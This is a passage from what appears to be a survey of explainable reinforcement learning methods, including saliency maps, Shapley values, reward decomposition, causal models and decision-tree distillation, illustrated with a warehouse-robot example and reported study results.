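Both of the main definitions require an interpretable model c. Vouros nevertheless classifies HIGHLIGHTS, which shows people clips of an agent at important moments, as a policy explanation method, though he remarks that it "by-passes the construction of an interpretable model". He says much the same about a method that shows *critical states*, those where the choice of action matters most. This conflict with the definitions is hard to see in his summary table, which lists the clips and the critical states themselves in its column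 for interpretable models.

LIME's linear model is explicit, and Vouros identifies it as a possible c_l. But he reviews LIME under model inspection, the only problem that doesn't require a c, though he adds that it contributes to outcome explanation.

One remedy is to keep the definition and classify the clips as inspection. That would be consistent, but it would make inspection harder to understand, because inspection is supposed to display elements of the agent's models at a low level of detail, and a film of the robot turning towards its charger displays behaviour. Dropping c from the definition would be worse, because any film of the robot would then count as a model explanation, even one of it standing still.

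Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, suggest a way out, though they were not writing about these definitions. They treat a summary as a set T of k examples, each a state with the action the agent takes there. A person who sees T forms an idea of the whole policy, π̂(T, M), where M is the way that person generalizes. The best summary is the one for which this reconstructed policy is most similar to the real one:

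choose T, with k examples, to maximize similarity(π̂(T, M), π)

On this view, the interpretable model is the viewer's mental model of the agent. Researchers can test its fidelity by asking viewers to predict what the agent will do in states they have not seen.

Lage and colleagues considered two forms of M. In imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and then how it would pursue that goal. They simulated both kinds of viewer in a grid maze, a small Pac-Man game and a model of HIV treatment. In most cases, the simulated viewer reconstructed the agent's behavior much better when the summary was made for its kind of viewer. They then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in the maze or the treatment task, and concluded that people generalize differently in different settings.

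For example, suppose a summary shows two clips of the warehouse robot in a clear aisle, charging when its battery is low and delivering when it is high. A viewer who goes by similarity may conclude that the battery alone determines what the robot does, and wrongly predict that it will deliver with a high battery in a blocked aisle. A viewer who thinks about the robot's aims might reason that a blocked aisle wastes time and correctly predict that it will charge.

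The definition should therefore be loosened only to let c be a model that people form from the examples, provided someone tests that model. This is a small change to Vouros's framework, which already includes the person's own model, P(σ | f(θ), f(φ); E), as the thing an explanation should improve, though his survey does not cover the modelling of people. His doubt about critical states is that people may find it hard to generalize to states they haven't seen, and such a test would measure this.

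A drawback of this change is that a summary's fidelity score depends on the viewer, whereas a decision tree has a single score for a given set of test states. The same clips may serve as a model explanation for an experienced operator but explain very little to a newcomer. More recent work tries to adapt summaries to their viewers. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring what people already believe about an agent when choosing what to show them.

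### Distillation and mimicking

Vouros distinguishes two ways to train c when it is an explicit model, both with a trained agent as the teacher. *Distillation* converts elements of the agent's networks into a readable model. *Mimicking* uses a record of the agent's behaviour, including the states it meets, the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. For the warehouse robot, an engineer could distil a decision tree from the activity inside its network, or log a month of trips and fit a tree to the log.

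People without access to the network, such as a customer who bought the robot, cannot use distillation. Mimicking doesn't require that access, but a log of 1,000 decisions would contain only about 20 with a high battery and a blocked aisle. Vouros also questions whether a mimic can be faithful to the agent's control logic and not just its choices.

This division concerns the evidence behind an explanation, while "outcome" and "model" concern what it explains, so any combination of the two is possible. Either version of the robot's tree could give the manager a general rule or give the worker the path that led to one decision. Vouros's table lists ten methods as mimicking. Seven explain the agent's policy as a whole, and three explain single responses.

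The only method classed as distillation in the table is a questionable example, because it estimates each action's chance of success from a stored record of the agent's past behaviour. A method by Zahavy and colleagues is a clearer example. It groups states by the activity they cause inside the network and uses the groups to build a simplified picture of the policy. Vouros labels its paradigm "generic", but the method fits his description of distillation and explains a whole policy.

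He concedes that other researchers do not clearly distinguish distillation from mimicking. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) describes mimic learning as a way to "distill knowledge" from deep models. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) presents a distillation method that can learn from a fixed set of trajectories, which in his terms would be mimicking. He reclassifies a paper by Coppens and colleagues that has "distilling" in its title but presents a soft decision tree that learns only from recorded states and actions.

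Q-values are the main source of confusion. They come from the agent's networks, so reading them requires access to the inside, but Vouros allows a mimic to consult them. Kontogiannis and Vouros (2023), in *XDQN*, rely on this. They train a deep network and a mimic side by side, on the problem of delaying flights to relieve crowded airspace. At regular intervals, the mimic learns to reproduce the network's Q-values by minimizing the average of

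(Q_mimic(s, a) − Q_network(s, a))²

over recent pairs of states and actions. The network in turn uses the mimic's Q-values to calculate the targets for its own learning. The mimic is therefore part of the agent's training, which is far from watching a finished agent from outside.

After training, Kontogiannis and Vouros can discard the network and let the mimic choose the actions. The mimic is then the policy itself, so it does not need to be faithful to the network. Although the mimic is supposed to be interpretable, it uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, and they acknowledge that this structure is very difficult to explain. They therefore apply a further method, which calculates how much each of the 81 features describing a flight's state contributed to a Q-value. They use the results to explain both single decisions and the policy as a whole.

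## Methods that explain a single action

The warehouse robot has a low battery, turns away from a clear aisle and goes to charge. People who ask why may want to know different things, and each of the main methods answers a different question.

| Method | Question about the action | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency | If one feature changes at a time, which change most weakens the preference for charging? | Battery (0.97); the aisle scores about 0 |
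| Shapley values | How far did each feature move the probability of charging from its average? | Battery +0.62, aisle −0.02 |
| Reward decomposition | Which expected gains and losses made charging better than delivering? | It saves 7 points on running flat and loses 2 on deliveries |
| Counterfactual state | What would have to be different for the robot to deliver? | The battery would have to be high |
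| Causal chain | What does charging lead to that earns reward? | A fuller battery, and so more deliveries |

All of these are outcome explanations, since they depend on the state the robot was in.

### Saliency by perturbation

A perturbation method changes one part of the input, runs the agent on the altered input and measures how much the output changes. It may remove a piece from the board in chess, or blur a small patch of the screen in an Atari video game. Repeating this for every piece or patch gives each one a score, and the scores form a saliency map.

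The methods differ in what they measure. Let s be the original state, s′ the altered one and â the action the agent chose. Greydanus and colleagues (2018), who studied Atari agents, used half the squared change in the action probabilities, ½|π(s) − π(s′)|², and half the squared change in the expected return from the state. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) used the change in the chosen action's Q-value, Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â).

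*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) showed that both approaches can highlight features irrelevant to the chosen action. In its chess example, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so both methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the action probabilities, so the method of Greydanus and colleagues marks the pawn, even though the value of the chosen move stays the same.

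Their own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two measures. *Specificity* is the drop in the chosen action's value relative to the alternatives:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The sum runs over all actions, so a change that makes every action worse by the same amount leaves P as it was. *Relevance* is high if the other actions keep their standing relative to one another. To calculate it, SARFA leaves out â, turns the remaining Q-values into probabilities in the same way, and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the altered and original versions. Then

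K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The feature's saliency, S, is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so it is low whenever either measure is low. For example, when Δp = 0.9 and K = 0.1, S is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

For the robot, suppose the perturbation switches a feature to its other value. Switching the battery from low to high cuts the relative value of charging, P, from 0.998 to 0.047. Since the robot has only one alternative to charging, K is always 1, and the battery's saliency is 0.97. Blocking the aisle hardly changes P, so the aisle scores about 0. Charging has a Q-value of 3 in the original state, 5 with a high battery and 2 with a blocked aisle, so the formula of Iyer and colleagues gives −2 for the battery and +1 for the aisle. It therefore ranks the aisle above the battery, even though only the battery affects the robot's choice here.

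Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with either no saliency map or a map made by one of the three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 57% | 72% | 41% | 25% |
| Average time | 78 s | 67 s | 71 s | 102 s |

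SARFA's maps helped players, but the other two kinds left them worse off than no map. (Puri and colleagues describe the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, which contradicts their own figures.) However, a map calculated for the correct move also hints at that move. The study therefore shows that SARFA finds the pieces that matter to a good move, but it doesn't test whether people understood the program better. The version of Stockfish used in the study also searched ahead and scored positions with heuristic rules, so it was not a reinforcement learning agent.

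In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered to the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated these pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, meaning an important piece had about a 92% chance of scoring higher than an unimportant one. The AUC stayed the same when Puri and colleagues altered each position by removing a piece the experts considered irrelevant.

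Iyer and colleagues had tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict what a Pac-Man agent would do next. Their saliency maps were as helpful as plain screenshots.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge several limits of SARFA. It removes features, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Some removals create impossible states, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. It also tests features one at a time. If either of two guards is enough to protect a piece, removing one changes nothing, so both may score zero even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

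### Atrey and colleagues' objection

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps. From 90 papers, they collected 46 saliency-based claims about agents. In 40 of these, the researchers not only said where the agent was "looking" but also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

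Atrey and colleagues object to inferring which concepts an agent uses from the pixels that affect its actions. Blurring part of a screen changes the picture but not the state of the game, and may produce an image unlike any the network saw in training. A person who sees a bright patch over an enemy in the resulting saliency map then concludes that the agent recognizes enemies and avoids them. To test such conclusions, Atrey and colleagues used versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game itself, and repeated the tests with three types of saliency map.

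The first game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around above them. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation was that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell if it moved left and rose if it moved right. The saliency still didn't match the original pattern when they also moved the ball and paddle left. The agent may have learned something about tunnels in one part of the screen, but it had not learned a general rule of aiming at them.

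In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the score display. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, but the saliency of the score over time was nearly the same in every case. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent's actions, since changing the score harmed its play, but they gave almost no information about how the score affected them.

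Atrey and colleagues had also noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient when they came close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies were weak, with some positive and others negative. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, so the apparent pattern was mostly absent.

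They conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their results count most heavily against claims about what an agent has learned in general. The experiments don't contradict the narrower claim that blurring a given patch in a given frame would have changed that output. This claim is true by construction, but it is rarely what people want to know.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reply in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accepting most of the criticism and trying to develop better practice. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the sums over a fixed set of 50 inputs. This gives a profile they can compare between agents and track during training. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the profile must come from the network's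 weights and not from an object's size or colour. They also repeat the main results with several saliency methods and test whether differences in the profiles correspond to differences in behaviour. In Breakout, for instance, they change the colours of the bricks and of the display above them to see how well each agent performs.

Beylier and colleagues report that the profiles revealed unintended strategies and too much reliance on redundant senses, and that these patterns corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. They agree that a profile alone cannot establish that the agent uses a feature. Because their map is an average over 50 inputs, it describes the agent's general tendencies rather than the reason for any one action. For a single action, researchers can still do what Atrey and colleagues suggest, which is to change the game itself and see whether the agent acts differently.

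### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members with parties of 49, 49 and 2. Any two parties together have a majority, and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

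For an agent, the features take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the result when the agent knows only the features in the set C, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This is the same as revealing the features one by one, noting how much the result changes when i appears, and averaging over every possible order. Because the method tries features together as well as alone, it gives credit to both guards in the chess example.

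It is less obvious what an agent would do if it knew only some of the features, since its policy needs all of them. Beechey and colleagues take an average over the states the agent actually visits:

v(C) = E[π(a | S) | S agrees with s on the features in C]

The robot's table is enough to calculate the Shapley values. With no features known, the probability of charging is 40%, the share of time that the robot spends in states where it charges. Knowing only that the battery is low raises the probability to 100%. Knowing only that the aisle is clear lowers it to 35%, because the battery is usually high when the aisle is clear. The battery adds 60 percentage points if it comes first and 65 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.62. The aisle subtracts 5 points if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its value is −0.02. The two values add up to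 the full rise from 40% to 100%.

The same formula can divide up other quantities, and the results may differ completely. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the probability of an action, the return the agent actually gets, and a prediction of that return. (They call the return an "outcome", in the everyday sense of a consequence.) The predicted return averages 5.95 over the robot's time and is 3 in this state. The low battery contributes −3.15 to that prediction and the clear aisle +0.20. So the low battery makes charging much more likely but lowers the predicted return. Someone who saw only the −3.15 under the heading "why it charged" could easily conclude that the low battery had made charging less likely.

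A feature can also affect an agent's return without helping to predict it. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every state and no square helps to predict it. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent will lose unless it sees them and blocks the third, so those marks have a large effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues judged previous uses of Shapley values for agents to be incorrect or incomplete in an earlier version of this work, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). The 2025 paper attributes many of the problems to researchers not saying which quantity they were explaining.

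Shapley values are appealing partly because they are provably the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of their separate shares. But the proof applies only for a given v, and the choice of v can determine how the credit is divided.

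Beechey and colleagues show this with a car that follows the arrows on road signs and never uses the distances. The sign at one junction has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the next has a left arrow and 2 miles. Their formula gives the arrow and the distance equal credit, 0.25 each, for the right turn at the first junction, because either one is enough on this route to work out which way the car will go. An alternative v fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. It gives the distance no credit, but calculating it requires the car's response to signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own version because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. The alternative seems better for finding out which features the car uses, rather than which ones would let an observer predict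 its actions, at least where the invented states are not too strange.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, and each one requires an average over states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that trains one network to estimate v(C) for any state and set of features, and another to estimate the Shapley values directly. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Beechey and Şimşek then tried versions with 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states. The amount of training stayed about the same, at just over a million updates for the first network and about 700,000 to 800,000 for the second. In a variant, they replaced the first network with single states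 drawn at random from those that match the known features, which halved the training time on the small game.

Nobody can check the estimates for the large games against exact values, so Beechey and Şimşek offer an example instead. The agent has to find a four-letter code, and its next guess is CCCB. The explanation assigns most of the credit to guesses two to four, which show that the code consists of one B and three Cs. It assigns almost none to the first guess, AACA, which they call redundant by this point. However, guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue from the first guess rules out CCBC. The near-zero score for that guess might mean that the agent ignored a useful clue, or that the approximation missed the clue's influence. The example shows how easily people can mistake a plausible interpretation for a test of the explanation, a problem that Atrey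 and colleagues also criticized. Beechey and Şimşek say that user studies are still needed.

### Reward decomposition

Saliency and Shapley values both trace an action back to features of the state. Reward decomposition looks forward, to what the agent expects to gain or lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the fact that many rewards are sums of meaningful parts. One agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, had a reward with more than ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth. If the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part c, then

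Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the robot's reward consists of points for deliveries, a penalty for being stranded with a flat battery, and a small cost for wear, which replaces the cost per minute used earlier. Its Q-values with a low battery and a clear aisle could then break down as follows:

| | Delivery | Stranding | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Deliver | 6 | −8 | −1 | −3 |
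| Difference | −2 | +7 | +1 | +6 |

Charging has a positive value under "delivery" because a Q-value includes future rewards, and the robot will deliver parcels once it has charged. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a *reward difference explanation*. It explains why the agent preferred one action to another, and each number in it is a reason for or against that preference.

A reward with a dozen parts would give a dozen reasons, which may be too many to take in. The *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the critical ones. It first adds up the sizes of all the negative differences to get d, the total disadvantage of the chosen action. It then finds the smallest set of positive reasons that adds up to more than d. For the robot, d = 2. Stranding, at +7, is enough by itself to exceed this, so the explanation can leave out wear.

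The explanation also includes enough negative reasons to show why each of the chosen positive reasons is necessary. Juozapaitis and colleagues add up the chosen positive reasons, leaving out the smallest, and then find the smallest set of negative reasons whose total exceeds that sum. Here the only chosen positive reason is worth 7 points, so leaving it out gives a sum of 0, which the loss of 2 points on deliveries exceeds. The robot's minimal sufficient explanation is therefore "It charged because this lowered the expected cost of being stranded by 7 points, which outweighed a loss of 2 points on deliveries."

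These numbers are only useful if they match what the agent will really do, and some learning methods don't ensure this. An earlier method called HRA learns each part as if the agent will care about nothing else from then on. For the robot, the delivery values would be based on delivering as many parcels as possible and the stranding values on staying close to the charger, but the robot can't do both. Another method, drSARSA, learns the values of a policy that sometimes acts at random to explore, which is not the policy that people later ask about. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a method called drQ, which finds the best overall action in the next state and updates every part as if the agent will take that action. They prove that when the Q-values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

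In a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where the true values could be calculated, neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA came close to those values. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate Q-values explain this behavior. For walking into the wall, the Q-value for gold predicted that the agent could still collect gold, and the Q-value for treasure predicted that it would get the treasure anyway. The total was therefore higher than the total for taking the treasure, which would have ended the game.

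Reward decomposition has an advantage over a saliency map because the parts add up to the numbers the agent uses to choose. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider it appealing because it avoids some of the concerns about other methods. However, it requires a reward with meaningful parts, and the agent has to learn them separately during training, so it cannot explain an agent already trained on a single total. It also does not show which features of the state led to the estimates. The table shows that the robot expects to be stranded if it delivers, but not that a low battery is the reason. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) combines reward decomposition with saliency maps by giving each part of the reward its own map.

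The parts also don't show timing. An expected stranding cost of 8 could come from a risk on the next trip or from risks spread over the whole day. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each part again by when the agent expects to receive it. This also helps with the problem Yau and colleagues raised, that two quite different futures can have the same Q-value, provided the futures differ in the kind or timing of their rewards.

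An explanation can also replace points with a more familiar measure, the probability of success. Saulières describes work by Cruz and colleagues in which the agent learns this probability for each action in a second table, alongside its Q-values. "Charging gives an 85% chance of finishing the shift" (an invented figure) is easier to understand than a Q-value of 3, but it doesn't show the trade-offs that reward decomposition does.

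### Counterfactual states

A *counterfactual state* is a slightly altered version of the current state in which the agent would have acted differently, such as one in which the robot's battery is high. Such states are harder to produce for an agent that sees only a screen, because changing pixels at random rarely gives a screen that could occur in the game. In 2019, Olson and colleagues trained a neural network to generate altered Atari screens on which the agent takes a different action.

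In *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2022), Jasmina Gajcin discusses two ways counterfactuals for agents differ from those for classifiers. One is that the relevant change may lie outside the state. If a self-driving car fails to slow down and crashes, the most useful explanation may be that it would have slowed down if it had given more weight to safety than to speed. This explanation involves a change to the car's objectives, so altering the camera image would not reveal it.

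The other question is whether the agent could reach the counterfactual state. For a classifier, researchers usually look for an alternative that differs in few features and by small amounts, assuming that this makes it easy to reach. But an agent can only reach states through its actions. A robot with a high battery differs from one with a low battery in a single feature, but the robot with the low battery has to travel to the charger to reach the other state. In chess, moving a pawn back one square barely changes the board, but the rules don't allow it. Reachability matters most when someone wants to know how to bring about a different action. To understand why the agent acted as it did, a state that the agent could encounter at some point may be enough.

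### Causal answers to "why" and "why not"

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain an action by its effects. Their *action influence model* is a graph of variables in which each arrow stands for the effect of one variable on another when the agent takes a certain action. The arrows eventually lead to the variables that earn reward. A person draws the graph, and during training the program learns an equation for each arrow by regression on recorded steps, updating only the equations for the action the agent took.

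The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. To answer "Why did it build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. If the chain is long, it reports only the immediate effect, the variables just before the reward, and the reward.

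To answer "Why didn't it build barracks?", the program works out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, follows that chain too, and reports the differences. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot but would need three before building barracks made sense. The program's answer is that having more depots served the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

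Unlike a saliency map, an action influence model can be tested, because it can make predictions. Madumal and colleagues used its equations to predict the agent's next action in six environments. With the best of three regression methods in each, the predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft, 86% in a pole-balancing task, and between 57% and 74% in the other four environments. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticizes the equations for this poor accuracy. The accuracy may be poor because the model describes how actions affect the environment and not how the policy chooses between them. It can give a sensible purpose for an action even if the agent learned to take it for some other reason.

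Madumal and colleagues also ran a study with 120 people, recruited online and divided evenly into four groups. One group watched the StarCraft agent without any explanation. Another received explanations that named the variables an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one group in a standard version and the other in a more detailed one. The participants watched five 15-second clips, and after each clip the three groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

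| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, standard | 10.90 |

Participants given the standard causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given relevant variables (p = 0.034). The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the two weaker groups had learned very little, and even the best group was far from predicting the agent reliably. Half of the clips showed behaviour that participants could only work out by combining several explanations, and they did slightly worse on those clips.

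People also rated the standard causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but did not report understanding the agent significantly better.

Madumal and colleagues expected that better understanding would lead to more trust. They asked participants how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed, and found no significant difference between groups on any of these. They suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, the result doesn't count against the explanations, since a good explanation of a bad agent should not make people trust it more. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

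Saulières identifies the hand-drawn graph as the weakness of the method. A wrong arrow leads to a wrong explanation, however well the equations fit. Later researchers have tried to learn the graph from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that discovers the causal structure of the environment without help from experts and also works when the agent can choose from infinitely many actions, such as any angle of a steering wheel. Someone must still specify in advance which variables make up the environment. This is easy for the warehouse robot, with its battery and its aisle, but much harder for an agent that receives only camera images.

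## Methods that explain a whole policy

The warehouse manager wants to know what the robot does in every state, and methods that explain single actions would not give that explanation. Researchers have explained whole policies in three ways. They fit a readable surrogate model to the trained network, train a readable policy from the start, or select a few moments of the agent's behaviour for people to watch.

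### Extracting a decision tree from a network

A decision tree fitted to a record of the network's choices will eventually make a mistake. With an agent, unlike a classifier, that mistake leads to a state the network would never have reached. The record contains no such states, so the tree will probably make another mistake there. DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2011, avoids this by letting the tree act and labelling the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks. They found that DAgger worked better than simply imitating the networks' recorded choices on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

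Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added the network's Q-values to this procedure. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats a loop:

1. Run the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the network's action, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
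3. Draw a training set from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to a weight, w(s).
4. Fit a new decision tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in testing. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects from state s and the minimum runs over all actions. It measures how much the agent could lose by choosing badly in that state.

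Bastani and colleagues justify the weight with a small decision problem in which choosing a surrogate by counting matching actions gives the wrong one. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and, one step before the end, turns down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left makes the same choice in every state it visits except the one where the best policy turns down, and it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, but it collects a reward at the other end that is less than one point below T.

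On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and final answers together) that earned the maximum score of 21, as the network did. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Balancing a pole on a moving cart needed only three nodes, one test and two actions. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

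A tree with 769 nodes is much harder to understand than one with three. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in every test game. Using a verification program, they nevertheless found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

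That proof covers every permitted starting position, which no number of test games could do, but it applies only to the tree. The original network did not have the flaw near the edge of the screen, and it may have other flaws, so the proof gives no assurance to someone who keeps using the network.

VIPER's trees also have limits. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they are not the best available for their size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that they perform poorly whenever a tree approximates the network badly. Later researchers have also used trees as an intermediate step. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that distils a tree with DAgger and bases written explanations on it, so errors in the tree can carry over into the explanations.

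### Graphs and linear pieces

A tree gives the action for each state but doesn't show where the action leads. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) shows this with an *Abstracted Policy Graph*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow is labeled with the probability of moving from one group to another.

To build the graph, their algorithm first sorts recorded states by the action the agent takes. It then splits the groups further, each time on the feature that matters most. For a yes-or-no feature f, the importance within a group is the size of

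I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values V(s) of the group's states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the corresponding shares of states. Splitting stops when every feature's importance is below a threshold, which Topin and Veloso set to the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values in any state.

For the warehouse robot, that gap is 2. Its three charging states have values of 3, 2 and 3, which are too close together to split. The graph would have two nodes, "charge" and "deliver", with arrows showing how often one leads to the other. Every state would be in the correct node, because the algorithm first sorts states by the robot's actual actions. But the manager would have to look up which states belong to which node.

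Topin and Veloso tested the method on invented factory tasks, in which an agent makes items that require other items as parts. A task with 15 items has 32,768 states. A graph built from 10% of the unfinished states identified the features that mattered in a given state with over 93% accuracy, and one built from 80% reached 98.7%. As the tasks grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

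Topin and Veloso tested the method under favourable conditions, computing the agents' values exactly instead of learning them with a network. Grouping states by value is also risky in principle, because two states with the same value can lead to quite different futures, as Yau and colleagues showed. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the graphs were evaluated only computationally, so it is unknown whether they help people understand an agent better. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a related kind of graph that estimates the probability of each action and each next state from observed behaviour, without access to the agent's values.

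Trees and graphs suit agents with a few distinct actions. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a force, a tree with one fixed action at each end point can only approximate it in steps. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a separate linear function in each. Every region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest (a Voronoi partition).

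The algorithm starts with one region and one function, which it fits to 100 episodes of the network's behaviour. It then uses the agent's *critic*, the network that estimates Q-values, to find states where the function produces poor actions. Among the states far enough from the centre, it takes those where the function's actions have the lowest estimated Q-values, sorts them into clusters and places a new centre in each cluster. Then it refits all the functions and repeats the process. For comparison, Deproost and colleagues also placed new centres at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

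| Task | Network's return | Return, critic | Functions, critic | Return, random | Functions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

With the critic, the surrogates needed many fewer functions and lost little return, and on the walking task the return improved. Still, the surrogate for that task had a return 28% lower than the network's.

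The mountain car shows how readable the result can be. The car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. One run of the algorithm needed only three functions. In the region at the bottom of the valley, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

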